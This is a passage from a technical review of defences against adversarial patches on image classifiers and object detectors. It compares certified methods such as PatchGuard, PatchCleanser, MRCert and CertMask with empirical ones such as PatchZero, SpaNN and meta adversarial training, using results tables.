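On ImageNette, constant removal lowered clean accuracy only from 95.5% to 95.0%, but most ImageNet objects are large, so this is weak evidence about small ones. Xiang and colleagues also removed an 8×8 window at every position and counted the images the model misclassified at least once. This share rose from 4.1% without removal to 8.5% on ImageNette, and from 14.6% to 29.0% on CIFAR-10, whose images they enlarged to 192×192 pixels for BagNet.

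PatchGuard could instead remove a window only when it holds more than a fraction T of a class's evidence. An attacker can then stay just below the threshold, which raises the limit on a wrong class's evidence from t to t/(1 − T). With T = 0.6, PatchGuard removed a window from only 0.05% of clean ImageNette images, but certified accuracy fell from 86.7% to 38.7%. Xiang and colleagues therefore set T to zero.

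Training can spread the evidence for a class more widely across the image. In one experiment, additional training hid the region with the most evidence for the true class, so the network had to find support elsewhere. On ImageNet, this nearly doubled certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image, from 13.3% to 26.0%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

### Clipping and voting

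Clipped BagNet, another defence from 2020, keeps every local score but limits its size. It replaces a score u with tanh(0.05u − 1), which always lies between −1 and 1. A score of 20 becomes 0, while scores of 100 and one million both become approximately 1. At each feature the patch reaches, the attacker can at most push the true class to −1 and a wrong class to 1. If the patch reaches k features, the prediction is therefore guaranteed to be correct when the true class leads by more than 2k on the unaffected features, which means a lead of more than 72 when k = 36.

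Clipped BagNet's robustness can be proved because its clipping limit is fixed. Yu and colleagues' clipping sets the limit relative to the mean feature size, so an attacker who raises the mean also raises the limit. Clipped BagNet still includes the attacker's scores, whereas robust masking removes most of their effect.

Levine and Feizi limit influence by voting. Their classifier votes on the label once for each horizontal position of a narrow vertical band, with the rest of the image blanked out, and the class with the most votes wins. They call the method derandomized smoothing because an earlier method used random selections of pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, so the earlier method could only estimate the vote from samples. The new method can count every vote because an image has no more bands than columns.

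The ImageNet experiments used bands 25 pixels wide in images 299 pixels wide, which gives 299 votes if bands at the edge wrap around. A patch 42 pixels wide touches 42 + 25 − 1 = 66 bands. The attacker can switch each of these 66 votes from the leading class to a rival, which cuts the lead by two each time, so a lead of more than 132 votes is safe.

Many bands contain nothing useful. Levine and Feizi let the classifier abstain on these, and also let it vote for several classes. On MNIST, where much of the image is black, this raised certified accuracy on validation images from 22.2% to 53.2%. On CIFAR-10 it made hardly any difference.

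The count of votes ignores where they came from, which can make the certificate stricter than necessary. Xiang and colleagues give an example with 11 votes in a row, where C is correct and W is wrong:

C C W C C W C C W C C

The correct class leads 8 to 3. If a patch can reach three votes, the rule requires a lead of more than six, so the image fails certification. But those three votes must be neighbours, and any three neighbours include at least one wrong vote. The attacker can therefore change at most two correct votes, and the correct class still wins 6 to 5. Robust masking takes the votes' positions into account, so it certifies the image.

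Voting has an advantage over PatchGuard when the patch size is uncertain. The same 299 votes can certify an image against different patch sizes, and a lead of 200 votes is safe against any patch up to 75 pixels wide. PatchGuard must choose its window size in advance. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) calls PatchGuard's guarantees brittle because they disappear if the patch is even slightly larger than planned. Overestimating the patch size only slightly reduces the share of images certified. On ImageNette, PatchGuard certified 86.0% of images against a 1% patch when its window was sized for a 4.5% patch, compared with 89.0% when the window was the right size.

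### Results on ImageNet in 2020

The table gives Xiang and colleagues' results for the early certified defences, which later defences have surpassed. An undefended ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 76.1%. Clean accuracy for the two masking defences varies slightly with window size, and the figures here are for the 2% patch.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
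|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard on BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| PatchGuard on band classifier | 43.6% | 19.7% | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

Much of PatchGuard's lead comes from its training. With ordinary training, it certified 13.3% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image, nearly twice as many as Clipped BagNet but slightly fewer than derandomized smoothing. On the band classifier, where the special training was impractical, replacing the vote with masking raised certified accuracy by less than two percentage points.

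PatchGuard is much faster than the band methods. It took 16.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 387.9 for derandomized smoothing, which runs its classifier once for every band.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes also make certification hard, since the true class must outscore 999 others. On the ten classes of ImageNette, the same defence certified 86.7% of images against a 2% patch. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rises from 26.0% to 52.9% if the true class only has to stay among the top five, so in many of the uncertified images only a few classes could outscore the true one.

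### What the network loses, and what later designs recovered

A feature with a 17-pixel field may respond to an eye or a piece of fur, but it can't detect that two eyes lie above a nose. Adding up the evidence doesn't recover this information, because the sum is the same however the parts are arranged. BagNet-17's clean accuracy on ImageNet was 56.5%, almost 20 points below ResNet-50's. Losing information about arrangement matters less where the label depends on fine texture, as in Pawlowski and colleagues' tissue images.

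Because of the bound, widening the receptive fields isn't a simple remedy. The table combines the bound with PatchGuard's results on ImageNette for a patch 32 pixels wide.

| Field width | Features reached per side | Share of map reached | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 3.4% | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| 17 | 6 | 5.3% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| 33 | 8 | 11.1% | 96.3% | 86.0% |

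Clean accuracy rises with receptive field width, but certified accuracy is highest at 17 pixels. Against a larger patch, covering 6.2% of a CIFAR-10 image, the narrowest fields have the highest certified accuracy, at 37.5% compared with 20.6% for the widest.

By 2023, Xiang, Wu and colleagues had recovered much of the lost accuracy. They trained new BagNets and built transformers that apply attention only within small groups of tiles, so each feature depends on only part of the image. They combined the features safely using the masking procedure of PatchCleanser, a defence that hides parts of the input image. The table gives their ImageNet results against a 2% patch, with PatchGuard for comparison.

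| Design | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| BagNet, 17×17 fields | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115.1 |
| BagNet, 33×33 fields | 70.8% | 42.2% | 136.8 |
| BagNet, 45×45 fields | 72.4% | 34.9% | 132.5 |
| Transformer, 32×32 fields | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| Transformer, 224×32 fields | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| Transformer, 224×32 fields in the first six of 12 layers | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |

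Better training accounts for most of BagNet-17's gain in clean accuracy. Without any defence, its accuracy rose from 56.5% to 67.3%, and the defended version improved by the same 10.8 points. The source of the gain in certified accuracy is less clear, because both the training and the way of combining features changed.

The transformer with 224×32 fields comes within about five points of an unrestricted transformer's 83.7% accuracy. It recovers accuracy partly by relaxing the restriction, because its fields span the whole image in one direction. The image divides into seven such bands. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch two of them, and one 34 pixels wide can touch three. This design was the most sensitive to larger patches of those Xiang, Wu and colleagues compared.

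The last design in the table restricts receptive fields only in the early layers and lets later layers combine information from the whole image. It nearly closes the gap in clean accuracy, but it is more than five times slower than the fully restricted version because the later layers must run many times for each image. It certifies fewer than half of the test images.

### Carrying the idea to object detectors

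An object detector outputs a list of boxes with labels, so a certificate for a single label doesn't apply to it directly. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) addresses hiding attacks, in which a patch makes a detector miss an object such as a pedestrian.

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a BagNet with 33-pixel fields. A window of 8×8 features slides over the BagNet's map, and a robust classifier decides for each position whether the window shows an object or background. DetectorGuard adds up the scores, discards the class labels and keeps only the locations with strong evidence of some object. It then compares this objectness map with the detector's boxes:

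- If a box covers the evidence, DetectorGuard accepts the box.
- If the detector reports a box where the map shows nothing, DetectorGuard also accepts it, because the BagNet misses many real objects.
- If a cluster of evidence lies outside every box, DetectorGuard raises an alert and withholds its predictions for the image.

To hide an object, an attacker must therefore fool both the detector and the map. The certification program assumes that the detector fails. For each patch position, it sets every local score the patch can reach to zero, the lowest value clipping allows, and recalculates the map. An object is certified if it was detected correctly in the clean image and a cluster of evidence remains inside its true box at every patch position.

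The certificate guarantees that DetectorGuard will either detect at least part of this object or raise an alert, whatever a single patch of the stated size contains. A box that has the wrong label or covers only part of the object still counts as a detection. The certificate doesn't rule out false boxes where there is no object. It also doesn't prevent an attacker from causing alerts on purpose, which could disable a system that has no driver to take over.

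Xiang and Mittal tested 32×32-pixel patches, about 0.6% of the image, on 500 images each from COCO, PASCAL VOC (everyday photographs with 20 classes of object) and KITTI (road scenes). The table shows the share of objects certified when the ordinary detector was YOLOv4, set to find 80% of objects in clean images (60% for COCO).

| Data set | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object | Objects smaller than the patch |
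|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| COCO | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% | 44.5% |
| KITTI | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% | 44.6% |

On clean images, average precision fell by less than one point on all three data sets, and DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 1.6% to 4.0% of images. On one graphics processor, DetectorGuard took about twice as long as the detector alone.

The low certified shares come mainly from the objectness map. Replacing YOLOv4 with a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images raised the share for distant patches on PASCAL VOC only to 28.6%. Shrinking the patch to 8×8 pixels added only 2.0 points for close patches and 2.8 for patches on the object. Under the bound, the smaller patch can still affect five features per side, down from eight, because most of that number comes from the 33-pixel receptive field. Many objects also produce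 too little evidence on the map to be certified, even before an attack.

Classes with larger objects had a higher share of certified objects. For dogs in PASCAL VOC, the share was about 60% with a patch close to the object. A patch can completely cover many of the smallest objects, leaving no visible object pixels from which a defence could recover them.

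## Certified defences that mask parts of the image

PatchGuard removes suspicious evidence from the feature map, so it needs a network whose features each depend on a small region. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead hides parts of the image before classifying it. If a mask covers the whole patch, the attacker can't influence the prediction, however wide the network's receptive fields are. PatchCleanser therefore works with any classifier, including ResNets and transformers. But the defender doesn't know where the patch is, and has to find a trustworthy prediction among many that the attacker may control.

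### A set of masks that covers every position

A 32×32-pixel patch can take 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions in a 224×224 photograph. Trying a separate mask for each position would be far too slow, so PatchCleanser uses fewer, larger masks.

In one dimension, let the masks be m pixels wide and start s pixels apart. A patch p pixels wide that sticks out of the first mask must start at least m − p + 1 pixels after that mask does. The second mask covers it if it starts no later than that, so the smallest sufficient mask width is

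m = p + s − 1.

For k masks per side, an image n pixels wide and a patch p pixels wide, the stride between masks is s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the stride is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. At least one of the 36 masks fully covers the patch wherever it is placed, but each mask hides 8.2% of the image, four times the area of the patch.

### Two rounds of masking

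PatchCleanser classifies an image in up to three steps:

1. It applies each mask on its own and classifies the result. If all 36 predictions agree, it returns their label.
2. Otherwise, it finds the most common label and examines every mask that gave a different one. It adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If the prediction never changes, PatchCleanser returns that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, it returns the most common label from the first step.

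Suppose there are four masks, A to D, and a patch makes a dog look like a cat. Only mask B covers the patch. The model predicts "cat" with masks A and C, making it the most common label, so PatchCleanser tests B and D, which gave other labels.

| First mask | Alone | With A | With B | With C | With D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| D | fox | fox | dog | fox | fox |

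"Fox" fails because adding B changes the prediction. "Dog" passes, although a simple vote among the four masks would have chosen "cat".

### Why a wrong label cannot win

The guarantee's only condition is two-mask correctness, which means the classifier must label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice.

Let H be a mask that hides the patch. With H in place, the attacked image and the clean image are identical. The prediction is therefore correct with H alone and with H plus any other mask. This rules out a wrong label at each step:

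- If all predictions in the first step agree, they agree with H's prediction, which is correct.
- If another mask gives a wrong label, adding H as the second mask produces the true label. The prediction changes, so the wrong label fails the test.
- If the most common label is wrong, H is among the masks that PatchCleanser tests in the second step. H passes with every second mask, so PatchCleanser returns the true label and never reaches the third step.

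The proof assumes nothing about the classifier's predictions when any part of the patch is visible, so the attacker may control all of them. One round is therefore not enough, because it guarantees only one correct prediction, and counting labels cannot identify which one it is.

To certify a test image, the defender checks the model's 666 predictions on the clean image under 36 single masks and 630 pairs of different masks. If any prediction is wrong, the image is not certified, even if no real patch could exploit the error.

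In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Xiang and colleagues computed patches against an undefended transformer and then applied PatchCleanser. Accuracy was 77.2% with a short attack at one position and 69.9% with a longer attack at ten positions. Certified accuracy was 63.6%. An attack designed for PatchCleanser might have brought accuracy closer to the certified figure.

### ImageNet accuracy and computing cost

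The table gives results on the full ImageNet test with 36 masks. ResMLP is a network that mixes information between image tiles without convolution or attention.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended (2% patch) | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82.3% | 81.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| Transformer (ViT) | 84.8% | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
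| ResMLP | 80.2% | 79.4% | 58.4% | 53.8% | 50.7% |

PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Even with the ResNet, it certifies about twice as many images as PatchGuard against a patch covering 2% of the image.

The transformer's lead over the ResNet grows from about 2 points on clean images to 9 points in certified accuracy. A single adversarial tile fooled transformers more easily than ResNets, but once a mask hides the patch, the classifier only has to cope with missing pixels. Transformers tend to do this well, which is consistent with their resistance to natural corruption in Gu and colleagues' tests.

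Training can teach a network to tolerate masks. Xiang and colleagues used Cutout, which hides random squares in the training images, with two squares of 128×128 pixels. Against a patch covering 2% of the image, this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 41.6% to 53.0% for the ResNet, but only from 59.4% to 62.1% for the transformer.

The main drawback is the extra computation. The undefended transformer took 16.7 milliseconds per image, while PatchCleanser with 36 masks took 672.4, about 40 times as long. Using four masks reduced this to 78.8 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3% on a sample of 5,000 images. With fewer masks, each has to be larger to cover every possible patch position. For a 32-pixel patch, four masks must each be 128 pixels wide, so a pair can hide almost two thirds of the photograph.

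An image that causes disagreement in the first round needs further predictions, up to 666 in total. Xiang and colleagues describe a faster variant that compares the current candidate mask with another mask that gives a different label. It applies both masks together and discards the candidate if the result matches the other mask's label. Otherwise, it discards the other mask. A mask that hides the patch is never discarded, because adding another mask to it still gives the true label. Each comparison removes one mask, so 36 masks need at most 35 comparisons and 71 predictions, including those from the first round. The certified accuracy is the same, but clean accuracy is slightly lower because the variant can more easily return a wrong label on images without a certificate.

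Certified accuracy was generally higher for larger objects. At least one mask completely covers any object that fits within the assumed patch size, so the classifier must then recognise the object from its surroundings. Certified accuracy also varied between classes, from 100% for hamsters to 4% for screens, and object size explains only part of this variation.

### When one mask hides the meaning of a sign

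Early results on house numbers suggested that masking defences can struggle when a small symbol determines the class. On 32×32-pixel photographs of single digits, PatchCleanser with a normally trained ResNet had a clean accuracy of 96.6% but a certified accuracy of only 0.9%. Training the ResNet with Cutout raised the certified accuracy to 65.3%.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found the same weakness on German traffic signs from 43 classes. For ResNet-50, they used images 128 pixels wide and a 20×20-pixel patch, which covers 2.4% of the image. The formula above gives 36 masks of 38×38 pixels, each hiding 8.8% of the image.

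On a small convolutional network, a mask at the border caused an error on about 3% of signs, while each of the four masks over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59%. A speed-limit sign for 30 looks the same as one for 50 or 80 when its digits are hidden. With this network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the sample.

Their remedy, mask-aware training, hides part of every training image with two masks from the defence's own set. One mask is placed at a random position. The other is placed at one of the 16 central positions half of the time and at any position otherwise. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

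| Measure | Normal training | Mask-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Clean accuracy, with PatchCleanser | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy under attack, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Accuracy under attack, with PatchCleanser | 74.6% | 85.7% |

The small network's certified accuracy rose from 1.7% to 53.5%. Because the new training changes only the classifier, the proof still holds.

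The 85.7% is less informative than the 60.0% because it could fall under a better attack. Saxena and colleagues computed each patch for a random position and against the undefended network, so their attack did not account for the masks.

The work is a preprint that tested 2,000 of the 12,630 available test images and trained each network once per setting, so it is unclear how much the results vary between training runs. All the patches were digital, and the experiments did not test the sign readers in actual cars. The increase of 55 points is too large for sampling error to explain, but the comparison with normal training may make the method look more novel than it is, because PatchCleanser's default training already includes Cutout, which had a similar effect on house numbers. Training a network with Cutout on the same signs would show how much the defence's own masks and the bias towards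 the centre add.

### What the classifier can still use

When a sign's central symbol is hidden, its shape, border and colours may still identify a stop sign, but they cannot distinguish one speed limit from another. Part of a digit may remain visible beside a mask, but two masks side by side can hide a strip 76 pixels wide and 38 high, more than half the image's width. If both digits fit inside that strip, a 30 sign looks the same as an 80 sign.

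A trained network might still answer correctly for two bad reasons. It could use accidental clues, such as a background that often appears with one speed limit in the data. It could also give the same answer, say "50", for any red ring without digits. PatchCleanser could then certify signs that show 50, but not signs that show any other speed limit. In both cases the certificates would be valid for the test images, but certified accuracy could be much lower on roads with different backgrounds or a different mix of signs.

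The 60.0% total doesn't show whether mask-aware training helped with speed-limit signs. These 651 signs make up about a third of the sample, so the total could reach 67% even if none of them were certified. Saxena and colleagues do not report certified accuracy separately for these signs after that training. Measuring it for each class would be the most useful next step.

Smaller masks would leave more of the symbol visible. A grid of 100 masks would reduce the mask width from 38 to 30 pixels for the same patch, but it would increase the predictions needed to certify each image from 666 to 5,050. The masks would still be larger than the patch, and the classifier would still have to label the image correctly with two of them applied.

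### Masking only once

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single round of masking in which each possible patch position falls under at least k masks. If all predictions agree, CertMask returns their label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, it returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common one.

With k = 6 and the same type of transformer, Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch, 13.4 points more than PatchCleanser. But their theorems prove only that enough masks cover the patch, not that the rule for choosing a label then returns the right one.

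CertMask can return the wrong label even if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every mask. Suppose the correct label is "dog", and six masks cover the patch completely and give "dog". A seventh leaves a strip of the patch visible, but the strip is too thin to have any effect, so this mask also gives "dog". If all the others give "cat", no label appears exactly six times and CertMask returns "cat". Unless a further argument excludes such cases, the 75.5% isn't a certified accuracy in the sense used for PatchCleanser.

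An older defence called Minority Reports also masks the image once, but it guarantees only that an attack will be detected, and it may then give no prediction. It reached 74.3% under this weaker guarantee in Xiang and colleagues' comparison. CertMask's figure is close to that, which would be expected if its certification tests only one mask at a time.

CertMask's claimed saving in computation is also doubtful, because it uses many more masks than PatchCleanser. Lyu and colleagues say that CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But for a 32-pixel patch, with masks 48 pixels wide and k = 6, their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than the 666 predictions PatchCleanser needs in its worst case.

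### Masking features instead of pixels

PatchCleanser reruns the whole model for every mask. Xiang and colleagues' *PatchCURE* runs the early layers, which have small receptive fields, only once. It then masks parts of the resulting feature map, so only the later layers must be rerun for each mask.

The proof carries over if some mask hides every feature that the patch can affect. If there are seven bands and a 32-pixel patch can touch two of them, six masks that each hide two neighbouring bands are enough, and only 21 distinct predictions need checking.

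A defence that masks near the end of the network runs almost as fast as an undefended model. PatchCleanser is one extreme of the same design and masks the input itself. The kind of guarantee is the same wherever the mask is applied.

### Certificates for images with several objects

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) deals with images that may need several labels at once, such as "car", "person" and "dog" for a photograph of a street. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and applies an existing certified defence to each one.

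Suppose five classes are possible, three are present, and the defence certifies two of the present classes but neither of the absent ones. In the worst case, the attacker makes the classifier miss the third present class and report both absent ones. Recall, the share of present classes that the classifier reports, is therefore at least 2/3. Precision, the share of reported classes that are present, is at least 2/4.

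This count assumes that one patch can cause every possible error at the same time. But a patch cannot hide both the dog and the car if it hides the dog only when placed at the top left and the car only when placed at the bottom right. PatchDEMUX has a second certification method that uses the positions where a patch can cause each error to prove a better bound.

The table shows average precision, which summarises precision and recall, with PatchCleanser as the underlying defence.

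| Data set | Undefended, clean | Defended, clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 91.1% | 85.3% | 44.9% |
| PASCAL VOC | 96.1% | 92.6% | 56.0% |

These figures aren't comparable with ImageNet accuracy, because the task and the measure both differ. The extra questions don't have to multiply the computation, since one run of a multi-label classifier on a masked image gives the answers to all of them.

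### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certification needs an image's true label, which a camera in use doesn't supply. The classifier's prediction for the image as received could replace the true label, but then a successful attack would always prevent certification. This is because the classifier would predict the true label when a mask hides the patch, and that label differs from its prediction for the unmasked image.

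Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) solve this in *MRCert* by starting the guarantee from the received image instead of the clean one. If the received image contains one patch, the clean image differs from it only within that region, so an attacker could recreate the clean image by placing a patch on the received one. If MRCert can prove that no patch added to the received image would change its answer, it must give the same answer for the clean image.

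The proof has to cover images with two patches, the one already present and a hypothetical second one. MRCert therefore uses up to four masks:

1. If no pair of masks changes the original prediction, MRCert returns it. It issues a certificate if three masks don't change it either.
2. Otherwise, it looks for one mask whose prediction stays the same under any two further masks, and returns that prediction. A certificate requires a mask whose prediction survives any three further masks.
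3. If this fails, it looks for a pair of masks whose prediction survives any two further masks, but issues no certificate.
4. If everything fails, it returns the original prediction without a certificate.

The certificate means that MRCert would have given the clean image the same label. That label can still be wrong, because the classifier can make mistakes on clean images.

Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert on 500 ImageNet photographs with a patch added by a real attack. With 16-pixel patches, MRCert gave a correct and certified label to 35.1% of the images whose prediction the patch had made wrong. PatchCURE's figure was zero, as the argument above implies. When uncertified labels are also counted, MRCert was correct on 62.4% of all the attacked images and PatchCURE on 67.6%. The gap was wider with 32-pixel patches, at 49.0% for MRCert and 62.2% for PatchCURE. PatchCURE is therefore the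 better choice when only accuracy under attack matters, while MRCert suits a system that can treat certified answers differently from the rest.

The next table compares the methods on clean ImageNet photographs. A 16-pixel patch covers 0.5% of the image, and a 32-pixel patch covers 2%. The PatchCURE and MRCert figures come from Zhou and colleagues, and the PatchCleanser figures come from that method's own evaluation.

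| Defence with a transformer | Clean accuracy, 32-pixel patch | Certified, 16 pixels | Certified, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | not reported | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 39.5% |

MRCert loses more certified accuracy as the patch grows because the classifier must tolerate three masks instead of two. MRCert is guaranteed to issue a certificate, whatever patch an attacker adds, only if the clean image withstands every combination of four masks. Only 38.7% of the photographs did so for 16-pixel patches, and 15.6% for 32-pixel patches. A competing method based on voting reached 30.5% and 12.1%, and its clean accuracy was only 71.4%. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

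### Larger patches and second patches

PatchCleanser's proof no longer holds if the patch is even slightly larger than assumed. Its masks for a 32-pixel patch start 33 pixels apart. A 33-pixel patch has 192 possible starting positions in each direction, and all but four of them place it entirely inside a mask, but the attacker can choose one of those four. The best mask then leaves at most a narrow strip of the patch visible. That strip may be too narrow to cause an error, but the proof no longer rules an error out.

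The defender can plan for a larger patch by using larger masks. With 36 masks, Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1% of ImageNet photographs against a patch 64 pixels wide, and 20.5% against one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image. When the patch could be any rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels, instead of only a square, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% to 49.8% on a sample of 500 images.

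An oversized patch is more dangerous for MRCert than for CertMask, because MRCert issues certificates while in use. If no mask hides the patch, an attacker might make every masked prediction agree on a wrong label, and MRCert would certify it. With CertMask, a slightly oversized patch still fits inside some masks, but at some positions it fits inside fewer than six. The rule that looks for a label with exactly six predictions is then no longer justified.

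The ordinary proof fails for two separate patches because one mask may not be able to hide both. PatchCleanser can use pairs of masks in the first round instead, but certification must then check every combination of up to four masks. For 36 masks, that is 66,711 predictions per image. On the sample of 500 images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against a single patch that covered 2%.

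PatchDEMUX can handle several patches if its underlying defence can, but its better bound applies only to a single patch. Lyu and colleagues claim that CertMask's coverage extends to several patches only if the patches are close together. MRCert is meant to recover the label when an image already contains two patches, but it does not certify that label.

Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE could not certify any ImageNet photographs against two patches of 48×48 pixels. MRCert can guarantee a certificate for every image with one patch only if the classifier passes the same four-mask test, so at 48×48 pixels that guarantee also covers none of these photographs.

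## Defences without guarantees, tested by adaptive attacks

Certified defences assume a limit on the size and number of patches. Many other defences assume no such limit but have no proof that they work. Some find the patch and remove it before the model classifies the image. Others train the model on patched images so that patches lose their effect. Yu and colleagues' method of clipping large features also has no proof. The evidence for all these defences is the attacks they have withstood, so the evidence is weak if those attacks were weak.

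### Painting over the patch

In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues assume that adversarial patches are highly textured and look unlike natural images. They train a segmentation network to estimate the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. PatchZero marks the pixels whose probability is above one half, widens the marked area slightly to catch the patch's border, and fills it with the data set's mean colour. The classifier stays unchanged, and the defender doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape.

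An attacker who computes a patch only to fool the classifier makes no attempt to hide it from the segmentation network, so an adaptive attack has to fool both. The yes-or-no decision about each pixel gives the attacker no useful gradient, so Xu and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the attack. They also trained the segmentation network on such attacks.

The table shows ImageNet accuracy with patches covering 2% of the image at random positions. The attack in the last column uses a more refined search but can change each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

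| Defence | Clean images | Patch with free values | Patch with limited values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Patch location known | 81.6% | 81.4% | 81.3% |
| PatchCleanser | 80.5% | 64.3% | 63.6% |
| PatchZero, ordinary attack | 81.5% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| PatchZero, adaptive attack | 81.5% | 55.5% | 70.0% |

If the defender knows where the patch is, painting over it restores almost all the lost accuracy, so the hard part is finding it. PatchZero leads PatchCleanser by 11 to 13 points under the ordinary attacks. The adaptive attack with free values lowers PatchZero's accuracy by another 20 points and puts it behind PatchCleanser, although PatchCleanser did not face an attack adapted to it. The limited attack does more damage to the undefended network but less to PatchZero, so an attack's strength against an undefended model is a poor guide to how well it tests a defence.

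Missing even a few of a patch's pixels can reduce accuracy. On aerial photographs with a patch covering 9% of the image, PatchZero detected 99.8% of the patch's pixels under an ordinary attack and 98.8% under an adaptive one. The patch has about 5,900 pixels, so the number missed rose from about 12 to about 71. Accuracy was 92.9% on clean images, 85.0% under the ordinary attack and 76.4% under the adaptive one. PatchZero also missed a patch whose texture resembled the background, a case its main assumption excludes.

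### Raising an alarm

In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) detect an attack without removing the patch. They assume that a patch causes a dense area of strong activation in the network's first convolutional layer. Earlier detectors looked for such areas with a fixed threshold, and an attacker who knows the threshold can try to stay below it.

SpaNN applies 20 thresholds to the activations in an image, ranging from zero to 95% of the strongest activation. Suppose the strongest activation in a clean photograph is 10 and ordinary texture reaches 6. A threshold of half the maximum is 5, so the texture remains. If a patch raises the maximum to 30, the same threshold becomes 15 and only the patch remains. At each threshold, SpaNN counts the remaining positions and the clusters they form, and measures how spread out the clusters are. A small network then uses these 80 numbers to classify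 the image as containing a patch or not. The procedure does not depend on the number of patches.

The table gives detection accuracy on ImageNet for attacks that fooled ResNet-50. Half of the images are clean, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaNN | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Themis | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% |
| Jedi | 89.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
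| NAPGuard | 69.8% | 75.8% | 88.7% |

Themis assumes a single patch and is little better than guessing when there are four. SpaNN keeps its accuracy with four, although its training included only single patches. SpaNN was less accurate with an object detector, at 90.2% on photographs of pedestrians and 86.1% on PASCAL VOC. The pedestrian figure is imprecise because the test patch fooled the detector in only 66 of 288 images.

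In the adaptive test, the attacker tried both to fool the object detector and to lower SpaNN's alarm score. As the attacker gave more weight to lowering the score, the patch's effect on the object detector fell faster than SpaNN's ability to find the patch. This is encouraging, but SpaNN's thresholds and clustering block gradients much as PatchZero's pixel decisions do, and Byrd Victorica and colleagues describe no smooth approximation for them. If the attacker's search had no useful gradient from SpaNN, a better attack could do much more damage.

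### Training on patches that keep changing

Adversarial training needs no separate detector and adds no computation at inference. But the most damaging universal patch depends on the model's weights, which change at every training step. Computing a new patch at each step would be far too slow, and a model trained on a fixed set of patches may learn to ignore only those.

*Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) trains a model against 1,000 stored patches that change as the model trains. For each training image, the method tries five of these patches and picks the most damaging. It strengthens that patch in five small steps, trains the model on the result, and moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the stronger version. Each stored patch has its own target class, which keeps the collection varied.

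They tested the method on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64-pixel photographs, with patches covering 14% of the image. They used four kinds of attack, which differ mainly in how the search for a patch begins. "Worst" is the accuracy under the most successful of the four.

| Training | Clean | Search starts from noise | Search starts from part of a photograph | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
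| Universal adversarial training | 49% | 41% | 9% | 9% |
| Meta, patches start as noise | 58% | 56% | 32% | 23% |
| Meta, patches start as photographs | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% |

Universal adversarial training is an earlier method that develops a single patch. Its accuracy under attack drops from 41% to 9% when the attacker starts the search from part of a photograph. Metzen and colleagues' method has the same weakness, though milder, if its stored patches start as noise. Their best version keeps 53% accuracy under the worst universal-patch attack, only 6 points below its clean accuracy. The 53% does not apply to patches made for one image, which can fool the model more easily.

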